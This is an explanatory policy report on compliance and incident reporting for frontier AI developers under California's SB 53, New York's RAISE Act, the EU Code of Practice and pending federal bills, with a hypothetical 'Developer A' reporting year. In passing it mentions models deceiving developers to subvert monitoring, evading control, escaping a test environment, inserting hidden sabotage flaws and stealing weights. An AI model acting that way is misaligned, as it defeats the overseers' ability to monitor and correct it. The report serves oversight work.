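# Compliance reports from frontier AI developers: how regulators use them and which penalties for reporting failures deter

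## Who must report, to whom, and which rules are in force

In a compliance report, a company tells a government body, on a fixed schedule, what it did to meet its legal duties and what it found. Banks have filed such reports for generations, but in the United States the companies that train the most capable AI models have had a comparable duty only since 1 January 2026, when California's SB 53 took effect. New York and Illinois follow in January 2027, and the European Union has its own rules.

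The American reports concern catastrophic risk, which the California and New York statutes define in nearly identical words as a foreseeable and material risk that a company's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. Biased hiring decisions and bad medical advice fall under other laws.

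Before the statutes were passed, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed compulsory registration and reporting so that regulators could see how frontier models were being developed, along with safety standards and a means of enforcing them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first attempt at such a law, SB 1047, in 2024, then convened a working group to reconsider the approach. He signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025).

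### What regulators cannot see for themselves

Outsiders can test a model after its release, but before then they need the developer's permission, and some models are never released.

SB 53 limits what outsiders learn about models that a company uses only internally. The law requires a developer to publish a report on a model when it deploys it, and the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. A model kept for the company's own engineers therefore doesn't trigger this requirement. The state receives only a confidential summary of the developer's assessment of the risks from internal use. According to an analysis of the bill by the California Legislature, a late amendment removed the risk assessments for internal models from the public disclosure requirements and sent them to the state instead. A single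 agency is thus the intended outside reader for the models that may matter most.

Near misses are even harder to see. Under both SB 53 and New York's law, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or loss of control over a model is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. Under that definition, a developer does not have to report a theft that has so far hurt nobody. The one important exception is a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, which counts even without injury if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. But the evidence of such deception would normally be in the company's own logs.

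In June 2024, a group of current and former OpenAI employees argued in an open letter that AI companies would not voluntarily share what they know about risks. The letter, which the California State Assembly quoted in its analysis of SB 1047, cited companies' "financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and their "weak obligations" to share this information. The legislature was milder in SB 53, finding that the major developers had already adopted voluntary safety frameworks but that not every company's reporting was consistent or sufficient.

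*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, accepts that government depends on companies for much of the technical expertise. The law therefore leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check their claims. SB 53 also lets members of the public report incidents and protects employees who come forward, but these channels provide information only if someone decides to use them.

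### Kinds of duty, kinds of failure

Information reaches a regulator by three legal routes. Compliance reports are due on a schedule, and incident reports are due within hours or days of an event. In an information request, the regulator demands particular documents or answers.

Some reporting failures are easier for a regulator to notice than others, which matters for penalties. A quarterly report has a due date, so the regulator can see when it is late. The regulator also knows when a developer refuses an information request, because it made the request. But if no incident report arrives, the regulator cannot tell from the reports it receives whether the company hid an incident or had none.

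American state laws have few provisions on information requests. SB 53 does not expressly empower the receiving agency to demand documents, and its list of punishable violations does not include refusing to answer a question. New York requires each large developer to name three contact people for official inquiries, but its list of violations does not include refusal either. The new office there may, however, consider adding reporting requirements by regulation. Under the EU AI Act, by contrast, the European Commission can require documents and information from the company behind a general-purpose AI model, and can fine a company that refuses or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

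A report can be missing, late, incomplete or false. A late report still reaches the regulator, and the delay is easy to measure. An incomplete report is hard to recognise unless the reader already knows what it should contain. A false report can do more damage than a missing one, because it gives a regulator who believes it a reason to stop looking.

Neither California nor New York sorts failures in this way. Each statute has one penalty clause that covers failing to publish or transmit a "compliant document", failing to report an incident, making a prohibited false statement, and breaking one's own safety framework, with the amount depending on severity. The "compliant document" wording covers both missing and incomplete reports, and probably late ones. False statements are a partial exception, because the ban covers only those that are materially false or misleading. It also exempts statements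 that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so good faith alone does not excuse a careless claim.

The punishment can be a fine or a criminal sanction. A fine here means a money penalty without a criminal conviction, which either a court imposes (a civil penalty) or a regulator does (an administrative fine). A criminal sanction requires the conviction of a company or a person, which in American courts takes proof beyond reasonable doubt. It can bring a criminal fine or, for a person, prison. The penalty clauses of SB 53 and the New York law provide only for civil penalties.

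### Who is covered

California and New York use computing operations and revenue to determine which developers are covered. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A large frontier developer also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. New York adopted these thresholds only in the amendment that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026. The law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that they match California's.

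The $500 million revenue threshold determines which duties and penalties apply. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but only a large one must write and follow a frontier AI framework (its account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk) and submit summaries about internal use. The main penalty clause in each state also applies only to large frontier developers. For example, a start-up that has raised several billion dollars and trained a model above the computing threshold, but has earned very little so far, must report incidents to California within the statutory time, yet SB 53 sets no penalty if it never does. This gap may be narrow today, since the best-known developers earn far more than $500 million, but a developer with little revenue could still build a dangerous model.

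From 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions that determine which developers the state's law covers. New York's law covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state, and exempts accredited colleges and universities doing academic research.

The European test has no revenue condition. The AI Act places its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". It presumes that a model is in that class once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

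### Who receives the reports

In California the reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, the agency that coordinates the state's response to wildfires and earthquakes. It reviews the incident reports, but only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives the job to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. The final text published by the New York State Senate also requires large developers to pay proportionate shares of the office's costs. *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026), the codified section on registration, bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers ownership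 and contact details and has little to do with safety, but the regulator can use it to identify which developers should be reporting.

The office, known as DIGIT, made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*) and opened its registration portal on 10 November. A week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to pursue violations, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that hiring for it was under way. As in California, the attorney general has to sue for the main penalties, though DIGIT can itself impose smaller ones for registration failures. DIGIT must also consider passing the incident reports and risk summaries it receives to the attorney general.

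Illinois has the third state law, SB 315. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and New York statutes as legislation built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The law starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Its new element, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), is a yearly independent audit for large frontier developers from 2028.

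In the EU, the European Commission both receives developers' reports and enforces the reporting duties, supervising general-purpose models through its AI Office. Providers of these models have had these duties since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them, including by administrative fine, since 2 August 2026.

| Instrument | Legal status, early December 2026 | Body responsible |
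|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force since 1 January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; attorney general sues |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 | DIGIT receives reports; attorney general sues |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Enacted; takes effect at the start of 2027 | State authorities |
| EU AI Act | In force; enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 | AI Office of the European Commission |
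| FRONTIER Act (US Congress) | Bill | New regulator in the Commerce Department |
| MONITOR Act (US Congress) | Bill | New regulator in the Commerce Department |
| SAFE AI Act (US Congress) | Discussion draft | New regulator in the Commerce Department |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Task force without statutory authority |

### Bills in Congress

No federal statute requires these reports. Hashim, Irwin and Ford compared the three serious proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (4 December 2026) and found that each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and give the government power to block dangerous ones.

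The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan proposal in July 2026. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it without the formal support of its Republican co-lead, Jay Obernolte, and the new version sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside the companies, so the regulator would depend much less on what developers choose to report. Most of the draft's measures would start only after 18 months.

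None of the three bills has become law, and none would override stronger state laws. Sponsors must reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

California and New York can each designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to their own. A developer may then choose to follow the federal standard, but it violates the state law if it falls short. Failing to follow federal guidance that carries no penalty of its own could therefore lead to a state penalty.

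### The White House accord

Federal policy has so far been based on agreement with companies. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (June 2026) described the administration as relying on voluntary cooperation from developers and focusing on cybersecurity and national security. President Trump signed an accord on AI safety with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 29 September (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

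A task force called the Super Intelligence Force, under Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, oversees the accord. It has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). In October it nonetheless told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Clayton may also allow the industry to set up its own body for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

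The accord contains four commitments but no dates. Those followed on 3 December and are listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to hold" a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and a company that misses a date faces no penalty under the accord.

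The accord may still have some force. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act's approval requirement as "in effect formalizing" the administration's current approach, which suggests that the White House has leverage over releases that is not set out in any statute. But that leverage depends on who holds office, and a company cannot look up the consequences of breaking a promise in advance. State law fills a small part of this gap. A large developer that hires no auditor by 31 December has broken a voluntary pledge, but if it falsely announces that an auditor is at work, it has probably made a materially false statement about its management of catastrophic risk, and California's attorney general can sue over that.

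## What a periodic compliance report contains and when it is due

In September 2024, two years before the White House accord, the US Commerce Department proposed mandatory quarterly reports. A company that planned to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, or that ran a very large computing cluster, would have had to notify the department every quarter and then answer questions about training, the security of the model's weights and the results of safety tests. The proposal's legal basis was an executive order President Biden signed in October 2023. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the department never made the rule final.

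Earlier in 2024, Noam Kolt, Markus Anderljung and colleagues had argued for broader reporting in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*. They wanted developers to share safety-critical information with government, industry and civil society, partly so that policymakers could write better-targeted rules. SB 53, which California enacted the following year, has the same three-month reporting interval and computing threshold as the Commerce proposal, but its reports cover much less.

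### Scheduled duties in California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to send the Office of Emergency Services "a summary of any assessment" of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. The statute does not specify what the summary must contain. As worded, a developer could comply without naming a model, a test or a result, although a summary that conveys no information might not count as a "compliant document".

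The word "any" might also lead a developer that carried out no assessment in a given quarter to conclude that it had nothing to send. Stopping assessments altogether would be legally risky, because the developer's frontier AI framework must describe how it assesses risks from internal use, and failing to follow the framework is itself a violation.

Three months is only the default. A developer in California may choose another "reasonable schedule" if it tells the agency in writing. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the model-evaluation organisation METR, describes this as a schedule arranged with the agency, but the statute does not require the agency's consent. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same three-month default, and a developer can depart from it only if the state's new AI office agrees.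 A company could therefore switch to half-yearly summaries in California by letter, if that interval is reasonable, and still have to submit quarterly ones in New York.

Both states also require a large developer to review its framework at least once a year. If the review leads to a material change, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A review that changes nothing produces no filing, and neither state requires the developer to confirm that the review took place.

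Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* calls New York's and California's frameworks identical, while Kodama and Chen consider New York's more demanding. Both statutes cover the same ten topics, from risk thresholds to the security of unreleased weights. But New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California requires it only to describe how it "approaches" them. A developer that follows New York's wording should satisfy both statutes.

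Every frontier developer must also publish a separate transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model, giving basics such as the release date, languages and intended uses. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. Companies post these reports and the frameworks on their websites, and neither statute requires them to send the documents to the regulator. New York's office may consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks.

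New York's disclosure statement has the most precise list of fields of any state filing. It covers every name the developer does business under, its addresses and its three contact people. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, and everyone who did in the previous five years. For a publicly traded company, the threshold is 50%. The developer renews the statement every two years, or sooner if a frontier model changes owners or the information materially changes. The statement does not have to list the developer's models.

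### The EU's Model Report

The European Union's reporting schedule comes from the Safety and Security chapter of its Code of Practice, which elaborates on the AI Act. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that a provider can follow the Code or show compliance in another way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the chapter, according to Kodama and Chen, and Meta has declined to sign. According to the Commission's guidelines, companies outside the Code may receive more information requests because the AI Office will know less about how they comply.

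A signatory must give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time it places a model on the EU market. The Office receives the full report, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The Code's text on artificialintelligenceact.eu allows the full report to arrive up to 15 business days late if the Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith. The signatory must then supply an interim report without delay, with its reasons for going ahead and any information about material changes in the wider risk landscape.

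The report covers much more than an American transparency report. The company describes the model's architecture, training and expected uses, the versions on the market or in use, and the principles the model should follow, including its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation). It must also justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable, including the safety margins it applied, and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

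Those conditions are useful to a regulator because the developer names them before knowing whether they will occur. For example, if a developer argues that a model is safe because it cannot operate other software, connecting the model to such software undermines the argument and warrants a new report.

A Model Report must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks. It must also explain how the company conducted and scored each evaluation and how it drew out the model's full abilities. For each relevant evaluation, the company must provide at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more. The company must also describe the limitations of its safeguards and include any available reports from outside evaluators. If it used no outside evaluators, it must explain why the Code allowed that.

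A signatory must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification no longer holds. The Code's examples include serious incidents and near misses. The signatory must also send an update at least every six months for each of its most capable models on the market. It can skip the six-month update if the model's capabilities and behaviour have not changed, if another model will replace it as the signatory's most capable within a month, or if the model qualifies as similarly safe to one already assessed. Each update carries a version number and a log of what changed and why, and must reach the AI Office within five business days of internal approval. If a signatory deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an update, it must finish the update before releasing the change.

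The Code also requires an assessment of the company's framework every 12 months, or sooner if there is reason to doubt the framework. The assessment includes a list of every time the company departed from its framework and why. A regulator would learn a lot from that list, but the Code's notification clause covers only the framework and its updates, so the AI Office may have to ask for the assessment.

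### Annual audit reports

Developers write all of these documents about themselves. Illinois will also require a yearly independent audit from 2028. New York's bill originally included a similar requirement, but legislators removed it before passage, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, describes in detail what such an audit could report. It went to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The details here come from that first version, not the later revision. The bill would require an annual audit of every developer that, over the previous 36 months, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.

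The auditor would state whether the developer had substantially complied with its own framework, describe each material deviation and the reason for it, and recommend improvements. The report would assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible for the framework had real authority. It would list the audit staff, their conflicts of interest, the methods they used, and the kinds of information they reviewed. The lead auditor would sign it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would publish a redacted copy and send that copy to the Commerce Department.

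A company can pass this kind of audit by faithfully following a weak framework. For the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months, the bill would therefore also have a federally licensed independent verification organization assess whether the framework is good enough. The organization would report at least every six months, sending each report to the government and the developer at the same time so that the developer could not withhold a bad one.

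The developer would have 14 days to tell the assessor what it had done or planned to do about each recommended correction. The assessor would then have another seven days to give a signed opinion on whether those steps were adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer would send the government its framework, a summary of the main findings and the assessor's opinion. If the assessor later learned something that invalidated its findings, it would have to send a supplemental report within seven days.

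### What starts an incident clock

Incident reports run on much shorter deadlines, and the rules differ in what starts the clock.

| Rule | Deadline | The clock starts when the developer |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days | discovers a critical safety incident |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | determines that an incident has occurred, or learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that it has |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act, imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | discovers that the incident poses this risk |
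| EU Code, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| EU Code, serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days | becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| EU Code, death | 10 days | becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| EU Code, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | becomes aware of its model's involvement |
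| FRONTIER Act (bill, July version) | 72 hours | learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief |

SB 53 does not define "discovering". Suppose an engineer notices strange network traffic on Monday, the security team concludes on Wednesday that somebody has copied a model's weights, and the lawyers decide a week later that the event meets the statutory definition. Any of those days could be the day of discovery. The text gives some support to a late date, because the developer has to discover a "critical safety incident", which is a legal category. A court might well reject this reading, because it would let a company postpone its deadline by delaying its own analysis.

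New York's wording mostly removes that incentive. The 72 hours run from the company's determination or from when it has facts that justify a reasonable belief, presumably whichever comes first, since the second trigger would otherwise add little. The Code similarly covers cases where a company suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model was a cause. But New York kept the undefined word "discovers" for its 24-hour rule, and none of these texts specifies whose knowledge counts as the company's, although an overnight security contractor may know of a breach many hours before any manager does.

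A developer must send the 24-hour report to an authority suited to the incident, such as the police, which may not be the office that receives its other reports.

A reporting deadline applies only if the event counts as an incident. California and New York exclude thefts and losses of control that have injured nobody. The Code includes a serious breach in which weights leave secure storage, even if nobody is physically harmed. The July draft of the federal FRONTIER Act drops the injury condition for both theft and loss of control. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that another federal draft, the Great American AI Act, also requires no actual harm, though that draft leaves out models that deceive their developers.

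The states also ask for less information about each incident. Their forms cover only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to, so an early mistake can stay on file. Under the Code, the first report must also cover the harm, the chain of events, the model's role, and the company's response. The company then updates the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and sends a final report analyzing its causes within 60 days after that.

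### What makes an entry checkable

A regulator can check an entry only if it contains something that other records could contradict. Consider Developer A, a hypothetical company with $20 billion in annual revenue, which uses a model called A-5 only inside the company. Its quarterly summary might read:

> We assessed the catastrophic risk from models we use internally and found that it remained acceptable. We have appropriate safeguards in place and continue to strengthen them.

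Or it might read:

> From 1 April to 30 June 2027, 400 research staff used the 18 April version of A-5. We ran the cyberattack and sabotage tests that version 3.2 of our framework specifies. A-5 completed 4 of 10 cyberattack tasks; we apply stronger controls at 5. It inserted a hidden flaw in 1 of 200 sabotage trials; our limit is 2. We deviated from the framework by not running the biological-weapons test, which it requires before extensive internal use. We will complete the test by 15 August. Since the last summary, we have allowed A-5 to start training runs. One corrective action, logging those runs, remains open and is 30 days late.

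Below the longer entry is the name and signature of the company's chief risk officer.

Both entries could be true, but it would be very hard to show that the vague one was false, because "acceptable" and "appropriate" are the company's own judgements, which the good-faith exemption may well cover. The longer entry contains about a dozen facts. If the logs show that A-5 completed seven cyberattack tasks, the report is false. If the biological-weapons test has not happened by 16 August, the regulator will know to ask about it.

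The version date matters because developers keep modifying their models, so a test from March may reveal little about the model that staff are using in June. The threshold has to appear beside the result because an outsider can't interpret "four tasks completed" without knowing that the limit is five, which means the next version could well cross it. The change since the last summary also matters, because old test results may understate what A-5 could do once it can start training runs.

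Tests the company did not run are the easiest item to leave out. If a report lists only completed tests, a reader cannot tell whether the company skipped the biological-weapons test or never needed it. None of the rules requires a general list of skipped tests. The Code comes closest, because it requires an explanation when no outside evaluator took part and includes departures from the framework in the yearly assessment. The FRONTIER Act would require the six-monthly assessor to describe any limits on its own work.

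If a named person at the company must sign the report, that person has a personal reason to read it before it goes out. Under the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, auditors and assessors would sign their reports. The Code requires internal approval of a Model Report but doesn't list the approver's name among the contents, and the California and New York statutes require no signature on the quarterly summary. A law can require a signature without also exposing the signer to a charge of perjury.

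### Developer A's reporting year

Assume that A has signed the EU Code and releases a model called A-4 in the United States and the EU on 1 February 2027. A-5 stays inside the company all year.

In May somebody steals the weights of A-4. An engineer notices unusual traffic on Monday 10 May, and on 12 May the security team concludes that an outsider has probably copied the weights. Nobody has been injured. A approves a stricter framework and a revised Model Report on 14 June, and considers the incident resolved on 30 July.

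| Date in 2027 | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 1 January | | Disclosure statement | |
| 1 February | Publishes transparency report | Same document | Model Report |
| 31 March | Internal-use summary | Same summary | |
| 17 May | No report due | No report due | First incident report |
| 14 June | | | Incident update |
| 21 June | | | Updated Model Report and framework |
| 30 June | Internal-use summary | Same summary | |
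| 12 July | | | Incident update |
| 14 July | Publishes new framework and justification | Same document | |
| 28 September | | | Final incident report |
| 30 September | Internal-use summary | Same summary | |
| 21 December | | | Updated Model Report |
| 31 December | Internal-use summary | Same summary | |

These are the latest dates the rules allow. A could skip the December update if A-4's capabilities and behaviour had not changed since June. Otherwise the three authorities receive 17 filings over the year: four in California, five in New York and eight in Brussels.

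Much of the duplication is harmless. A writes four internal-use summaries and sends each twice. Its transparency report serves both states. A system card (the technical document developers commonly publish with a new model) counts as this report if it contains the required information. A can also reuse much of the Model Report's text on A-4 in its public documents.

A reports the theft to the AI Office within five days of the security team's conclusion, but the offices in California and New York receive no incident report. The June summary concerns internal use, so A need not mention the theft there either. The first sign of it in either state might be the justification that A publishes in July for its stricter framework, and even that could refer to security in general terms, provided it wasn't misleading.

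Now suppose that the stolen copy had already contributed to an injury, that A's staff knew this by 12 May, and that its lawyers formally classified the event on 20 May. New York's deadline would be 15 May, five days before the lawyers finished. California does not define "discovery", so its deadline would be 27 May if the word means learning the facts and 4 June if it means reaching the legal conclusion.

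Other information is not due to any authority on a fixed date. The states receive summaries about A-5 but not the test results behind them. The EU Model Report for A-4 must describe in general terms how future and more advanced models may differ, but a Model Report for A-5 is due only if A decides to sell it. If A-5 escapes a test environment and engineers shut it down before it hurts anyone, A probably does not have to include the event in an incident report to either state, unless it involved deception that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

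No authority automatically receives a yearly account of whether A followed its own framework, either. California and New York require A to follow the framework but not to report on whether it did, and the EU's adherence assessment has no delivery date. The audit in the FRONTIER Act would provide this account, and the bill would also have required A to report the May theft to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.

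### The paperwork objection

Without fixed reporting dates, the developer alone would decide when a change was big enough to report, and the regulator would again be unable to tell whether a company that filed nothing had nothing to report or was concealing a change. Developers can object that 17 filings take up the time of the people who do the safety work, and that fixed dates produce reports even when nothing has changed. They can argue that a company should report only when a model's risks shift. The Code partly meets this objection by waiving the six-monthly update for an unchanged model.

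Much of the material also exists already. California's and New York's legislatures found that the major developers were publishing frameworks before the law required them. The Code requires a description of intended behaviour, and GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* points out that this formalises something OpenAI and Anthropic already publish. One framework can also serve several regulators. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) illustrates how this could work, drawing mainly on the Code and secondarily on SB 53 and existing company policies.

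The cost is small for a company of A's size. If A employed 20 people full-time to write these filings, at $500,000 per person, it would spend $10 million a year, or 0.05% of its revenue. A start-up could not afford that as easily, but in California and New York a frontier developer below the revenue threshold has to produce only basic transparency reports and incident reports, and under the Code small and medium-sized companies can give less detail.

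The objection is strongest for incidents. In the first three days after a breach, Developer A's staff have to contain it while lawyers work through three definitions and several deadlines. A shared definition and a single form would spare them some of that work, and regulators would lose no information. Cutting the entries on deviations, skipped tests and overdue corrections would deprive regulators of the information companies are least likely to publish voluntarily. These entries can also be short, as Developer A's checkable entry on A-5 takes little more than a hundred words.

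## How a regulator checks whether a report is true

Suppose Developer A lies in the detailed version of its June summary. It reports that A-5, the model it uses only internally, completed 4 of 10 cyberattack tasks, but its own logs show 7. The developer applies stronger controls at 5. A regulator has several ways to catch the lie, but the ones that take the least effort will probably fail.

| Check | Who can do it | What it could reveal | What it misses |
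|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A clerk with a checklist | A missing model version, threshold or test | A false entry in a completed field |
| Comparison with earlier reports and published system cards | An analyst who follows AI testing | A test that A ran in March and dropped in June | A false figure that A repeats everywhere |
| Comparison with incident reports and employees' accounts | An investigator with technical training | An escape in a quarter that A described as uneventful | Events that nobody reported |
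| Questions to the developer | A lawyer and an engineer together | An answer that contradicts the summary | A consistent lie |
| Testing the model or auditing the records | Several engineers with secure computers and access | Seven completed tasks in the logs | Dangers that the test was never designed to find |

A completeness check can only catch missing items that the rules specifically require. SB 53 doesn't list what the quarterly summary must contain, so a clerk in California can confirm little more than that a summary arrived. The EU Code of Practice does list required items, which lets a clerk notice, for example, that an evaluation includes three sample outputs instead of the required five.

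Comparison becomes more useful as reports accumulate. An analyst can check whether the September summary includes the biological-weapons test that A had promised to complete. The analyst can also ask why the system card for A-4, which is on sale, describes a test that no summary mentions for A-5. But both checks only compare A's statements with each other. If the 4 in the company's results table is wrong, honest colleagues will still copy it into every later document, so comparing those documents won't reveal the error.

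An incident report might expose the error by accident. If A-5 breaks into another company's network in July, its June score of 4 out of 10 would look suspect. Otherwise the regulator has to ask for the logs, hear from somebody who has seen them, or repeat the test.

### Who does the checking

A regulator does not need many people to read the reports, even though some are long and its staff have other work. Developer A sends eight filings a year to the EU's AI Office and five to the New York office. If ten developers did the same, the AI Office would receive 80 a year and the New York office 50. Before the AI Office's enforcement powers began, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, so each of them would have two filings a year to read.

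Testing is harder to staff. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) described the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small and the pool of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller. It cited a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that the EU employ at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

The American offices are at an earlier stage. New York's has only just begun to hire. California's Office of Emergency Services has recruited at least one specialist, a co-author of the Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and others on implementing SB 53. The state has to compete with AI developers for staff. According to the report's list of contributors, another co-author has since joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

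### The EU's powers, from dialogue to testing

The AI Office prefers to begin informally. In a published answer about its new powers, the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" with developers "a first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. The Office held such dialogues for a year before it could compel anyone to answer.

A developer can decline to cooperate in a dialogue with a regulator. In May 2026 the Commission welcomed OpenAI's intention to give it access to GPT-5.5 and said it would like similar access to Anthropic's Mythos. Agence Europe (2026) reported that Anthropic had not yet agreed.

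The Commission's first formal step is to request information under Article 91 of the AI Act. It must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, the information it wants, the deadline, and the possible fines. A company's lawyers may write the reply, but the company remains responsible for its accuracy.

This power is useful even against a developer determined to reveal little. If A writes in a Model Report that A-4's risks are "acceptable", the Office can ask how many attack tasks A-4 completed on each run since April. A then has to give the numbers, refuse, or lie about something its own logs could disprove.

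If a developer's answers are insufficient, the AI Office can conduct its own evaluation of the model after consulting the board of member state representatives. Article 92 (ai-act-law.eu) also allows an evaluation to investigate systemic risks across the EU, particularly after a formal alert from the Office's scientific panel. Before requesting access to the model, the Office may open a structured dialogue with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards.

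The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets the Commission request access to a model's programming interfaces, source code, weights and hosting infrastructure. Evaluators may also inspect and change the system's state while they interact with it. The Commission can ask for all the access the developer's own staff have, and more. It can also make the developer switch off any logging of the evaluators' activity, where this is necessary to protect the evaluation. Otherwise a company could learn the test questions from the logs and prepare the model for the next round.

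The Commission can appoint outside experts to do this work. When judging their independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with developers in at least the previous 12 months. These ties do not automatically disqualify an expert, which is probably unavoidable because so many qualified people have worked for a developer. The developer under evaluation can object to an expert but cannot choose one.

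The Commission can also reopen a closed case if it later finds that it relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, so a developer's lie may not end the matter even if the Commission believes it at first.

Some models are harder for the Commission to check. Developers generally have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance with the EU AI Act, according to a client alert by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The Act also exempts research, and the scope of that exemption has already come up in the Commission's first cases.

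### The first EU requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", and providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties.

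Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed the requests in an interview that week. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission wanted to know what measures, including physical security, developers use to prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models. The Commission also asked how much access outside evaluators get, what developers do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of a model after release.

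Virkkunen did not name the recipients. Some developers of the most advanced models had received the safety questions, but others had not, because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately respond when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them.

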